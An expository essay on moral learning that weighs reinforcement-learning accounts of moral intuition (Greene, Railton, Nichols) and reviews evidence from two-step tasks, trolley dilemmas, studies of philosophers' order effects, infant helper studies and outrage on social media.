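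On 30 percent of trials, a computer error sent the wagon down the track the participant hadn't chosen. Either track could lead to disaster or a lucky escape, and the chances of each drifted over the 125 trials. A participant who directed the wagon to the reservoir might see it go to the closed track instead, where the colleague jumped clear. A model-free learner would then trust the rule more, while a model-based learner would attribute the good result to the closed track and trust the rule less.

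| Last trial | Repeated choice after good outcome | Repeated choice after bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon went as directed | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Computer error | 88.6% | 88.7% |

These results fit a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. When the wagon went as directed, both kinds of learning favored repeating a successful choice, and people did so slightly more often. After a computer error, the two kinds favored opposite choices, and their effects roughly canceled out. The average weight on model-based learning was 45 percent.

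Both effects were small. People repeated their previous choice almost nine times in ten regardless of what had happened, so most of their behavior reflected a settled preference for one of the tracks. Tahmasebi and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have learned about the tracks, or even the two keys they pressed, rather than strategies. The task used the same dilemma throughout, so it could not test whether the learning carried over to other dilemmas.

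### What a model-free score measures

These studies treat certain patterns in the two-step task as signs of model-free learning, but people can produce the same patterns by planning with a mistaken model. Suppose our visitor wrongly believes that the red bus's driver recommends good restaurants. He will take that bus again after his lunch at the harbor, and his choice will look model-free even though he planned it.

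Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. In their informal account, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that they had replaced abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects. They had expected the story to reduce confusion, but not to remove all evidence of model-free learning. Their earlier paper, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), shows that small changes to the task can also make purely model-free learners look as though they are planning.

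Lockwood and colleagues trained participants on the probabilities beforehand, and their statistical model fitted people's choices for the stranger as well as their choices for themselves. This makes it less likely that people were more confused when choosing for the stranger. They may still have reasoned differently on those trials, and the researchers grant that participants may have used something slightly more complex than pure model-free learning. Tahmasebi and colleagues still found a small model-free effect after giving participants a causal story, 30 practice trials and a comprehension test, so misunderstanding is a weaker but still possible explanation of their result.

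Even if people's learning in this task is model-free, it may not count as habit under the devaluation test. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce such habits in people through long training, although this method works reliably in rats. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of a shock to the wrist. Some practiced each signal twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. The students who had practiced more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Two of the other attempts repeated an experiment with three days of training, the only earlier one to have found that longer training produced habits in people.

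Thirty-three repetitions are far fewer than the number of times people lock their front doors, so these failures don't show that people lack habits. More recent methods have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone app whose users became less sensitive to devaluation after longer training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude 30 to 50 percent of participants and haven't yet compared the results with habits in daily life.

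An exploratory analysis in the app study also found that people who showed more model-free learning were *less* habitual when the reward lost its value. If this holds up, it is a problem for the moral research, because a high model-free score in the two-step task would not indicate the kind of habit that keeps a rat pressing a lever, or that supposedly makes people refuse to push the man in Footbridge.

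Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, warn more generally against matching the two kinds of algorithm too confidently with two kinds of mental process. Strategy learning illustrates this problem. A person who has often done well by thinking through the consequences may store a high value for that strategy. That person then plans out of habit, and it isn't clear which kind of process the resulting judgment belongs to. Similar learning may occur outside morality. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of a task influence how much people rely on planning or on past rewards.

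### An hour of feedback and a childhood

Participants in these experiments adjusted their choices after 13 stories, which shows that outcomes can quickly change how much weight people give to a rule. But like most of the people who learned Nichols's invented rules, they were adults who already had moral rules, so the experiments don't show that they learned their aversion to pushing people from rewards and punishments. Maier and colleagues found that no more than about 5 percent of participants in any group were best described as not learning at all. Since the task gave participants little information except outcomes, this result may overstate how much people learn from outcomes elsewhere.

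It is also unclear how much a short experiment should change people's aversion to violence. Suppose someone has experienced 1,000 violent acts that ended badly and then sees 13 that end well. If the stored value is a plain average of all these outcomes, the new ones account for only about 1 percent of it. If it is a running average with a learning rate of 0.3, they account for about 99 percent, and the aversion should have nearly disappeared. The unchanged reactions to the prop gun are therefore evidence against a habit that updates quickly, but they are compatible with one that updates slowly and with an innate aversion. People may also learn less from reading about an outcome than from experiencing it.

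Researchers could narrow this down by having people practice one harmless but violent-looking act for weeks, then measuring whether they recoil from it less and judge similar acts less harshly. The longest delay in Maier and colleagues' experiments was a little over nine hours, and nobody knows yet whether the changes last.

Maier and colleagues think the closest everyday counterpart to their task is learning from stories. In *Robin Hood*, breaking the rules for the greater good turns out well, while in *Les Misérables* breaking them has tragic consequences. A child may hear hundreds of such stories, many more than once, so they could plausibly shape lasting attitudes toward rules. But in both the stories and the experiments, someone has decided in advance which choice will turn out well.

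## Whether learned intuitions can be trusted in unfamiliar cases

A person who grew up on stories in which breaking the rules ends badly may face a choice in which it wouldn't, and their intuition may then mislead them. Railton argues for trusting intuitions on the grounds that the learning behind them is sophisticated. Greene accepts that the learning is sophisticated, and in his 2017 reply he describes their disagreement as one of emphasis. Railton had acknowledged that learned responses can be no better than the experience and concepts they draw on, but only as a caveat to a generally optimistic account. Greene thinks the caveat matters most because he sees resolving moral disagreements as the main job of moral philosophy. He is less worried about people who rely on intuition to get along with those around them.

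### Two requirements for a good intuition

According to Greene, people need *good data* and a *good trainer* to learn a good intuition. Good data are training cases that are representative of the cases where they will later use the intuition. A good trainer gives feedback that matches the values of whoever will judge the results. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean might do well in the Mediterranean but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba, however good her instructor was. And an instructor who doesn't know which fish are worth catching can ruin her training even if she never leaves the Caribbean. Greene blames bad feedback for many of the intuitions that divide people over public controversies, and bad data for intuitions about the strange cases that philosophers discuss.

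The training need not take place within one lifetime. Greene treats an animal's inborn fear of predators as the result of its ancestors' trial and error, and this fear may serve the animal better than anything it could learn by itself. He defends the intuition about Julie and Mark similarly, since evolution and culture have had a long time to shape intuitions in response to what happens when siblings have sex. Julie and Mark's contraception makes the biological consequences less relevant, but if they risked their relationship, as Railton thinks, the intuition still rests on good data. So people can have a well-founded intuition about something they have never done, while even extensive experience can leave them with an ill-founded one if the next occasion is different.

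### A hundred pushes

Greene distinguishes between flexibility in forming an intuition and flexibility in using it. A feeling may draw on years of varied experience and still be rigid at the moment of choice. People can decide to push the man despite their horror, but they can't decide not to feel it. Greene compares this with a camera that adjusts its automatic settings according to which photos its owner keeps. Those settings are already fixed when the owner takes the next photo, even if the conditions have changed.

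Suppose a woman has pushed people 100 times. Ninety-eight of the pushes went badly (−1), and two went well (+1), perhaps because she got someone out of the way of a bicycle. We can take the average, (2 − 98) / 100 = −0.96, as her cached value for pushing. She then learns from a very reliable source that her next push will turn out well. If she plans, she can add this fact to her model and immediately value the push at +1. But her cached value stays at −0.96, because only experience changes it.

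With a learning rate of 0.1, one good push would raise the cached value by 0.1 × 1.96, to about −0.76. The value would still be −0.04 after six good pushes and would become positive only after the seventh, at 0.06. She can't practice on the footbridge, since she has to decide before the first push.

Greene makes the same point with a rat whose favorite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. A warning might save a rat that plans, if it could understand English. A model-free rat would still favor the lever that delivers the food, because pressing it has been rewarded in the past.

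Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily help. A person who weighs a misguided feeling against a sound one may compromise between the two, or follow the misguided one if it is stronger. To know which feeling to discount, she needs some idea of how her feelings are likely to go wrong.

### When a story reverses the usual results

The woman's aversion to pushing people serves her well in ordinary life, where pushing usually does more harm than good. The footbridge case is set up so that pushing has the best possible result. Greene thinks such intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong questions," and he compares relying on them here to training in one maze and being tested in another.

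Philosophers have long used similar stories against consequentialism, the theory that only consequences ultimately matter. John Rawls asked readers to imagine a society in which enslaving a minority maximizes happiness. Robert Nozick imagined a monster that gets more happiness from eating a person than the person would get from her entire life. Most readers recoil, and many conclude that a theory must be wrong if it implies that such things are right.

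Greene replies that even stories that sound fairly realistic can fall outside the experience that shaped people's intuitions. For slavery to maximize happiness, the typical owner would have to gain more than the typical slave loses. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, the imagined institution has little in common with the slavery that people have learned to abhor.

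He adds that consequentialism is easy to attack because it gives definite answers. A critic can take any act that feels terrible because of its usual results and stipulate that this time the results are good. Virtue ethics is vague enough to avoid such counterexamples, and a follower of Immanuel Kant whose rule gives an awkward answer can look for a more sophisticated interpretation of it.

Greene has used trolley cases in his research for many years. Their artificiality helps researchers separate mental processes that usually work together, but he thinks it also makes people's verdicts about the cases poor evidence of what is right.

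### Three philosopher rats

Greene argues for consequentialism with a story based on the devaluation test. Three rats have learned to press a lever for food. Each has since eaten its fill and is back in front of the lever.

The first rat keeps pressing while unwanted pellets pile up on the floor. He says he is acting from duty, not for a reward, and tries to derive this duty from pure reason. Greene calls the result the "rat-a-gorical imperative," after Kant's categorical imperative. The second rat thinks the question is about character, and that any rat unmoved by such a lever must be poorly attuned to virtue. The third notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops. She still feels strongly that the lever must be pressed, and she knows that such feelings are usually worth heeding. But she also knows that the experimenters have put her in an unusual situation, where her feeling is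 probably misguided.

The rats are caricatures of Kant, Aristotle and the consequentialist John Stuart Mill, and Greene sides with Mill. Consequentialism has the same structure as model-based learning because both value acts by their outcomes. Greene therefore describes consequentialism as the result of applying model-based thinking to morality at the level of first principles. He argues that deontology and virtue ethics favor model-free thinking at that level. If hard moral problems require model-based thinking, this is a reason to prefer consequentialism.

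He thinks a consequentialist can rely on good habits most of the time, because calculating takes effort and leaves room for mistakes. But the consequentialist judges those habits by their results.

The story is persuasive partly because everyone agrees that the rats pressed the lever to get food, so they have no reason to press it once they no longer want food. A Kantian would deny that people refuse to kill only for the sake of good results, and the story contains no argument against that.

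Kantians can also question whether the intuition against pushing the man in Footbridge comes from unrepresentative experience. The push harms him just as pushes usually harm people, only more severely. The case is unusual because the push reduces the total harm, whereas pushing people usually increases it. So past experience of pushing is unrepresentative if morality depends on total harm, but not if it depends on what the pusher does to the man. Greene's diagnosis therefore partly assumes the consequentialist view that he uses it to support.

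Planning also differs from consequentialism as Greene understands it, which counts everyone's happiness equally. A planner can pursue any outcome, including her own comfort or her family's success, and model-based learning doesn't make her impartial. Greene defends impartiality more fully elsewhere, but the research on rats doesn't justify it. The learning account establishes only that a strong feeling that one must do something is not enough to show that one has a duty, because an outdated cached value could produce the same feeling.

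### Unconscious models

The example of the hundred pushes applies only to model-free intuitions. If Railton is right that the aversion to pushing the man comes from an implicit model, that model could in principle incorporate new facts immediately. Greene replies that an unconscious model is as hard to revise on the spot as a person's sense of grammar. If so, even an accurate model can mislead in an unfamiliar case, just as a rat with an accurate map will still eat poisoned food if it has no way of adding the poison to the map.

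Greene admits that the important distinction may be between fast, rigid thinking and slow, flexible thinking, whether or not the fast kind uses a model. But this weakens his argument for consequentialism, because if people's intuitions already come from a model that takes outcomes into account, rejecting them doesn't mean choosing model-based over model-free thinking.

Some evidence indicates that intuitive verdicts are less rigid than Greene suggests. Most of Railton's students approved of pushing a man onto a suicide bomber but not off a footbridge. Since they had presumably never done either, they must have responded to details they had just read. It remains possible, as Greene proposes, that they felt much the same aversion in both cases but overrode it more easily in the bomber case.

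### Doubting what the story stipulates

Another defense of the intuition is that people are right to ignore the stipulation, because nobody on a real bridge could be sure that one man's body would stop a trolley or that the workers wouldn't jump clear.

Let *p* be the chance that the man's body would stop the trolley, and *q* the chance that the five will die if nobody intervenes. If the push is certain to kill the man, then

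expected lives saved by pushing = 5pq − 1

With *p* and *q* both at 40 percent, pushing changes the number of lives saved by 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on average, a net loss. In Switch, the lever reliably diverts the trolley, and the lone worker has the same chance of jumping clear as the five. Pulling it saves 5*q* − *q* = 4*q* lives on average, or 1.6 when *q* is 40 percent. A person who cared only about the number of lives but didn't believe the story would therefore pull the lever in Switch but refuse to push in Footbridge.

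This is a good defense of the intuition as a guide to real situations like the footbridge case. But philosophers want to know whether pushing would be right if it were certain to save the five, and a feeling that comes from doubting that pushing would work isn't evidence about that case.

Doubt about whether the man's body would stop the trolley also can't explain the whole reaction. Greene's participants approved of dropping him through a trapdoor much more often than of pushing him, although his body is no more likely to stop the trolley if he is dropped.

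### The intuitions behind consequentialism

Consequentialists also rely on intuitions, such as that happiness is good and that it is better for more people to be happy than fewer. Greene agrees that every moral judgment ultimately depends on a value that the person doesn't derive from anything else. He borrows Henry Sidgwick's distinction between intuitions about particular acts ("perceptual"), about classes of acts such as lying ("dogmatic"), and about general premises ("philosophical"). Consequentialist premises belong to the last group. Because they aren't tied to any kind of act, a story that reverses an act's usual results doesn't make them less reliable.

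This protects the premises from one kind of error but doesn't make them reliable. People presumably learned to prefer more happiness to less in ordinary situations. Nozick's monster, whose happiness depends on eating people, is as far from those situations as Footbridge is from a shove on a playground. If unfamiliarity is a reason to distrust our horror at the monster, it is also a reason to be less confident that total happiness is what counts in that case. Greene's argument gives reason to doubt both, so the consequentialist needs some further reason to keep the premise rather than the horror.

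### Rational learning as a defense of intuition

One can doubt intuitions about unfamiliar cases without being a consequentialist. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* asks philosophers to give reasons for trusting their intuitions. It criticizes what it calls the *rational learning strategy*, the attempt to show that philosophers may use moral intuitions in their arguments because sophisticated learning produced them. The paper accepts the research on learning, including the work by Nichols and colleagues, but rejects the conclusion that it justifies this use of intuitions.

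The conclusion doesn't follow because learning can be rational without being reliable. Someone who tastes five sweet strawberries from the top of a box reasonably concludes that the rest are sweet, but she will be wrong if the seller put the only sweet ones on top. As *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* points out, whether a moral judgment is justified often depends on what caused it. For example, few people think that someone can reliably judge an act by how fond they are of the person who did it. The causes of a learned intuition include both the learning process, however sophisticated, and the examples that process had to work with.

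Defenders of learned intuition believe that it can extend beyond the examples it was learned from. Woodward and Allman argue that people with no experience of torture can learn implicitly that it is a poor way to get information, just from experience of people deliberately inflicting pain and humiliation on others. That is plausible if torture victims respond to pain and humiliation much as other people do. But the same experience would help little in judging a story which stipulates that torture works. So a philosopher who relies on an intuition about an unfamiliar case has to argue that the case resembles familiar ones in the respects that matter.

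Railton could object that people can't give reasons for everything, since reasoning itself depends on unreasoned trust. That is a good reply to someone who rejects all intuitions until they are shown to be reliable. But *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* demands reasons only for intuitions that philosophers use as evidence in arguments, often about cases unlike any that people have experienced. It also exempts intuitions that people have shaped entirely through explicit reasoning.

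Hutton (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs from them if they learn to notice warning signs. In moderately virtuous people, a misplaced emotion often comes with a sign such as a negative feeling about the emotion itself, a mood, or other people's reactions. For example, a man who is furious with his son may notice that he feels uneasy about his anger and that the people around them have gone quiet. Noticing these signs probably helps most with familiar mistakes, because in an unfamiliar case other people may share the misplaced emotion, so their reactions provide no warning.

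### Whether moral intuition is a kind of expertise

If some people had skilled moral intuitions, those intuitions might deserve more trust in unfamiliar cases. Lacewing reports in *Expert moral intuition and its development* that Haidt and the psychologist Darcia Narvaez both think of virtue as moral expertise, though they disagree about how much reasoning contributes to moral judgment. Some philosophers also regard virtues as skills that include a perception-like sensitivity to moral situations.

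In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and people have an adequate opportunity to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts who made good decisions by intuition.

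Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, such nurses detected life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but by asking about specific incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. This supports Railton's view that people can know more than they can explain. But the nurses eventually found out which infants were ill, and the researchers could compare the nurses' hunches with the test results.

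Everyday moral life partly meets the two conditions. People often find out quickly that a joke has hurt a friend, and they can learn to predict this. They have more trouble finding out whether they *wronged* the friend, because no later result settles the question. The footbridge dilemma meets neither condition, since hardly anyone has faced such a choice and nobody has learned afterwards whether their answer was correct.

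Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels, so feeling confident doesn't help them decide when to trust themselves. They also observe that most professionals are experts in some of their tasks but not in others, and that real experts can recognize when a situation is new to them. On this view, morally skilled people might be especially quick to suspect that their feelings about Footbridge are a poor guide, as the third rat does with the lever.

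### Testing professional philosophers

Moral philosophers have far more practice than other people in judging unusual cases. Some philosophers have argued that this practice protects them from the biases that experiments find in everyone else. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich pointed out in 2013 that this defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. They tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves rather than someone else doing it. The difference was about as large among philosophers as among other people but in the opposite direction, so philosophers' intuitions were different but no better in this respect.

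The order in which people read two stories should not affect their verdicts either. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that it influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics. The order also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers accepted. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who judged Switch before Footbridge, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who judged Footbridge first.

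Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tried to find conditions under which the effect would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant judged Switch and one other case, in which someone either pushes a man into the path of a runaway boxcar or drops him there by pulling a lever. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The averages for all participants were as follows:

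| Case | When judged first | When judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The order effects were about as large among philosophers as among the other academics, and specializing in ethics did not appear to reduce them. Among the ethics specialists, 26 percent gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems.

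Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, twice that of the others, but the order of the cases still influenced their answers just as much.

In a second test, participants read about a disaster that was expected to kill several hundred people. They could save a fixed number for certain or take a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79 percent took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32 percent when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

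This time, unlike before, philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders (59 and 62 percent), so the influence of order on their principles is uncertain. Its influence on their verdicts is better established. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

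These results count against the claim that philosophical training protects people from bias, but they are weaker evidence about the intuition that Greene distrusts. The rating for pushing the man changed by only 0.3 points, while the rating for Switch changed by a full point. People who have just condemned the push may rate Switch more harshly to be consistent, which would reflect reasoning rather than a faulty intuition. The verdict against pushing was more stable, but that doesn't show it is reliable, because an outdated cached value would be stable too.

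Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising. They still suspect that order and wording stop making much difference at a high enough level of expertise, but they have not found that level. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why practice may not have been enough. Philosophers can spend years judging unusual cases and finding out whether their colleagues agree, without finding out which of their answers were correct.

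## Whether moral learning follows moral truth or social approval

People get much of their moral training by finding out what others think of their judgments. This may not teach them anything about right and wrong. Railton points out that "learning is a success term." Someone can learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia but not that Sydney is, however many people say so. So if children learn that cruelty is wrong, there must be something they get right.

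Reinforcement learning succeeds, in a limited sense, when the learner's stored values come to match the rewards. A student whose history teacher gives high grades for agreeing with him may learn efficiently to agree with him but learn little history. What children learn about morality likewise depends on what they are rewarded and punished for.

### Three teaching signals

There are three ways a boy can learn not to hit people. If Blair is right, the boy finds it unpleasant when a playmate he has hit starts to cry. An adult may scold him for hitting or praise him for stopping. He may also simulate what the playmate feels, which he can do before he has hit anyone. In most homes all three discourage hitting, so we can't tell from his later aversion which of them produced it.

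The signals diverge when a society approves of a wrong. Suppose the boy grows up in a slave-owning household, where adults laugh when he hits a slave child. They also punish him for writing with his left hand. Later he works in an office where everyone takes bribes. From each signal alone, he would learn the following:

| Signal | Hitting the slave child | Taking bribes | Writing with the left hand |
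|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's distress | Wrong | Nothing | Nothing |
| Praise and punishment | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Empathic simulation | Wrong, if he imagines the child's pain | Wrong, if he thinks of the people who lose out | Nothing |

A society can't easily change how it feels for a child to hear crying, but victims can hide their distress, as a slave child will if crying brings more blows. Distress can also mislead, since children cry when they lose a fair race or get vaccinated, though nobody has wronged them.

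The boy can simulate the experiences of people he never sees, but what he imagines depends on what he believes about them. If adults tell him that slaves hardly feel pain, he will imagine less pain. Brain-imaging research that Railton cites suggests that people still react with distress to the pain of stigmatized victims. Whether that distress becomes concern depends partly on the observers' attitudes and on whom they hold responsible.

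A model-free learner combines these signals into a single value for each action in each situation. Suppose the slave child's crying counts as −2 for the boy and the adults' laughter as +3. The cached value of hitting the child in front of adults then approaches +1, and the value of hitting him in private approaches −2. The adults' approval has turned the boy's aversion into a preference when they are watching, although he dislikes the crying as much as ever. If he stopped caring what the adults thought, model-based learning would let him drop the +3 at once, but with model-free learning he would have to hit the child in front of them several more times before the value became negative.

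### Six marks of moral learning

Railton tries to assess whether people learn moral truths without first settling which moral theory is correct. He lists features that very different theories expect of moral thinking. They expect it to be impartial, general and consistent, to not rely on anyone's special authority, to guide what people think and do, and to treat harm and benefit as important in themselves. Scientific thinking has all of these features except the concern with harm and benefit. Consequentialists share that concern with deontologists, who recognize duties not to harm people and to help those in need, and with virtue theorists, who regard generosity as a virtue.

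If a child's values came only from approval, those values would depend on the authority of whoever approved. Evidence that children's values meet all six criteria would therefore show that children do more than conform, but not that their values are true, because two people can be impartial, consistent and concerned about harm and still disagree about abortion.

The list of tests is also less neutral than Railton suggests. Greene observes that groups differ in which people, texts and traditions they treat as moral authorities. Someone who thinks an act is wrong because scripture forbids it fails the test of independence from authority, and would probably reject that test.

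Railton thinks children have a practical reason to look at people impartially. An adult who plays favorites may be favoring the child today, but the child still needs to notice the favoritism, because the adult may later favor someone else. There is evidence that children evaluate adults this way when deciding whom to believe. As they get older, they become more willing to trust a reliable stranger over a less reliable familiar caregiver. But this helps the child, so it doesn't show concern for others. Infants of 12 to 16 months provide better evidence of such concern, because they try to work out why someone is upset and help without reward or encouragement.

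One could object that infants help only to relieve their own distress, and Kant dismissed sympathy as a moral motive on similar grounds. Railton sides with Hume, who argued that relieving someone's suffering satisfies us only because we already wanted that person to suffer less. Adults who hear about a runaway trolley could also avoid distress by refusing to get involved, yet in at least some cases a majority are willing to kill one stranger to save others.

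### Rules that no teacher can cancel

Developmental psychologists, notably Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana, have found that children distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention by the age of three or four. According to Railton's summary, preschoolers think moral requirements apply generally, concern harm or benefit to others, and don't depend on what an authority says. They also consider moral violations more serious than conventional ones. If an adult introduces a new rule that requires hurting someone, children of this age resist it.

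Researchers have found the distinction in a range of cultures. Railton doubts that many parents reward their children for distinguishing between what morality requires and what the adults in charge require. Children could still learn it indirectly through approval. Parents may say "that hurts him" about hitting and "we don't do that here" about eating with one's fingers, and a child could pick up the difference from such remarks. The recordings that Nichols's colleagues cite, in which parents mostly said "no!" or "don't!", suggest that such explanations are rare, but a child may not need many.

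Other findings are harder to attribute to approval or to visible distress. Young children console the victim of a moral wrong even if the victim doesn't look upset, which suggests they are imagining how the victim feels. From about age six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they cite animal suffering as their reason more often than children from vegetarian families do. Their families have taught them by example that eating meat is fine, and they usually haven't seen the animal suffer. This is Railton's best evidence that a child can reach a moral view that no one around them holds. But most children in such families keep eating meat, so even if the young vegetarians are right, their example also shows that children rarely break with what their families approve of.

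### Do infants prefer helpers?

Railton also relies on research by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, who showed infants a puppet-like shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down. In the original 2007 study, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In a later study, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that hindered someone who had hindered others. If infants this young evaluate strangers by how they treat other strangers, they probably did not learn to do so from praise.

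Two later studies did not reproduce the original result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues then ran a far larger test in 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Some saw the hill scene, and 49.3 percent of them chose the helper. The others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down, and 55.9 percent of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure was reliably different from chance.

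*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a more positive result from a different scene, in which the characters respond to someone with a ball. It measured where infants looked rather than which character they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, and the effect may be larger in the ball scene than in the hill scene. However, the infants had trouble with characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. Infants may also prefer to look at a character without approving of it.

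So researchers can't yet say that infants in their first year generally prefer helpers. This weakens Railton's claim that concern for third parties appears very early, but not his evidence about preschoolers, who have had time to learn. Even a preference at five months wouldn't clearly support learning, since it would also fit the view that infants are born with it.

### Feedback from one's own group

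Greene argues that moral learning often just reproduces the views of the learner's group. When people disagree about abortion or capital punishment, their gut feelings conflict, so Greene concludes that "moral intuitions must be wrong at least 50% of the time." At least one intuition in each opposed pair must be wrong, but that doesn't mean half of all people are wrong. If 90 percent have the correct intuition about a question, only 10 percent are mistaken. The argument also assumes that these moral questions have correct answers. It does show that learning an intuition isn't enough to make it correct, because people on both sides learned theirs.

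Greene thinks intuition handles conflicts between an individual and the group fairly well. Children everywhere learn not to hit, steal or break promises, and anyone who lives with other people keeps getting useful feedback about these things. Conflicts between groups are different because each group rewards its own view. Greene's example is climate change. A sophisticated learner may notice that believing in it (or doubting it) doesn't make them popular where they live. Their opinion has almost no effect on the climate but a large effect on their friendships, so they learn what their friends think from the feedback they get.

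Railton describes a defense lawyer who has a well-trained feel for juries and whose client belongs to a disadvantaged minority. Greene changes the story to show that sensitivity to people can serve a bad cause. In his version, the prosecutor has an even better feel for the jurors and wins by quietly appealing to their fears and prejudices, so that they convict an innocent man. Both lawyers have learned from years of feedback in court, but they can't learn from it which verdicts are just, because juries reward whatever persuades them.

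Railton could answer that the prosecutor's skill isn't moral learning, because it is partial and indifferent to harm. That seems right, but the prosecutor's intuitions would feel no less trustworthy to him than the defense lawyer's feel to her. To tell them apart, someone has to examine what each lawyer's intuitions respond to.

### Likes, shares and outrage

Social media record many people expressing moral views and receiving approval for them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, including Crockett, used this record to test whether approval reinforces outrage. They trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331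 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about staff dragging a passenger off an overbooked plane.

When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The effect is small, but it could add up across millions of users. The estimate accounts for how much people tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received. Feedback for negative tweets in general had a weaker effect in the Kavanaugh group and none in the airline group.

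The pattern resembles learning from prediction errors. Brady and colleagues compared each day's feedback for outrage with the average for the previous week. More feedback than usual predicted more outrage the next day in both groups, but less feedback than usual predicted less outrage only in the Kavanaugh group, perhaps because people notice likes more than their absence. Recent feedback also had less effect on users who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if their stored values had already settled.

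Users also expressed more outrage if the people they were connected with had more extreme political views, whatever their own views were. Likes and shares influenced users less in these networks. Users may not need feedback to learn what their network approves of if they can see it in their feed. But people who are already outraged may also seek out people with extreme views.

Two experiments, with 120 participants each, ruled out that explanation by assigning people to a network. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets. Half of the participants saw nine that expressed outrage, and the rest saw only neutral ones. They then chose 30 times which of two tweets to post, trying to get as many likes as possible. On the first choice, before any feedback, those who had seen outrage favored the outraged tweet by about 5 to 1, while the others favored the neutral one by 1.7 to 1.

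In the first experiment, outraged tweets brought more likes, and both groups learned to choose them more often. In the second, each group got more likes for the kind of tweet it had seen at the start, so one group learned to post outrage and the other to avoid it.

These findings don't establish that likes change people's moral intuitions. In the experiments, people were trying to please an audience, and Brady and colleagues stress that they measured expressions of outrage, not the feeling. A user could learn to sound angrier without judging anything more harshly. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* does report on felt outrage, which was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher when people had been using Twitter than when they hadn't. That result can't show that likes, or even Twitter, caused the outrage, since people may open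 the app because they are angry.

We have better evidence about which posts win approval online. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news organizations and politicians. People were more likely to share posts about the opposing political side than posts about their own. Words referring to the other side increased sharing 4.8 times as much as negative words did, and 6.7 times as much as words that were both moral and emotional. This fits Greene's worry well, because a person learning from such feedback would learn mainly to post about their readers' political opponents.

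### Why attitudes to gay people changed

Groups sometimes change their moral views, which would be hard to explain if people learned only what their group approved of. Railton cites the change in attitudes to gay people as evidence that learning can overcome a centuries-old prejudice. Like May, he thinks people changed their minds largely because they discovered that friends, relatives and colleagues were gay. They already had most of their evidence about these people, but the discovery made it evidence about gay people. Measures of implicit bias, meaning associations that influence people without their intending it, changed along with stated opinions, especially among the young.

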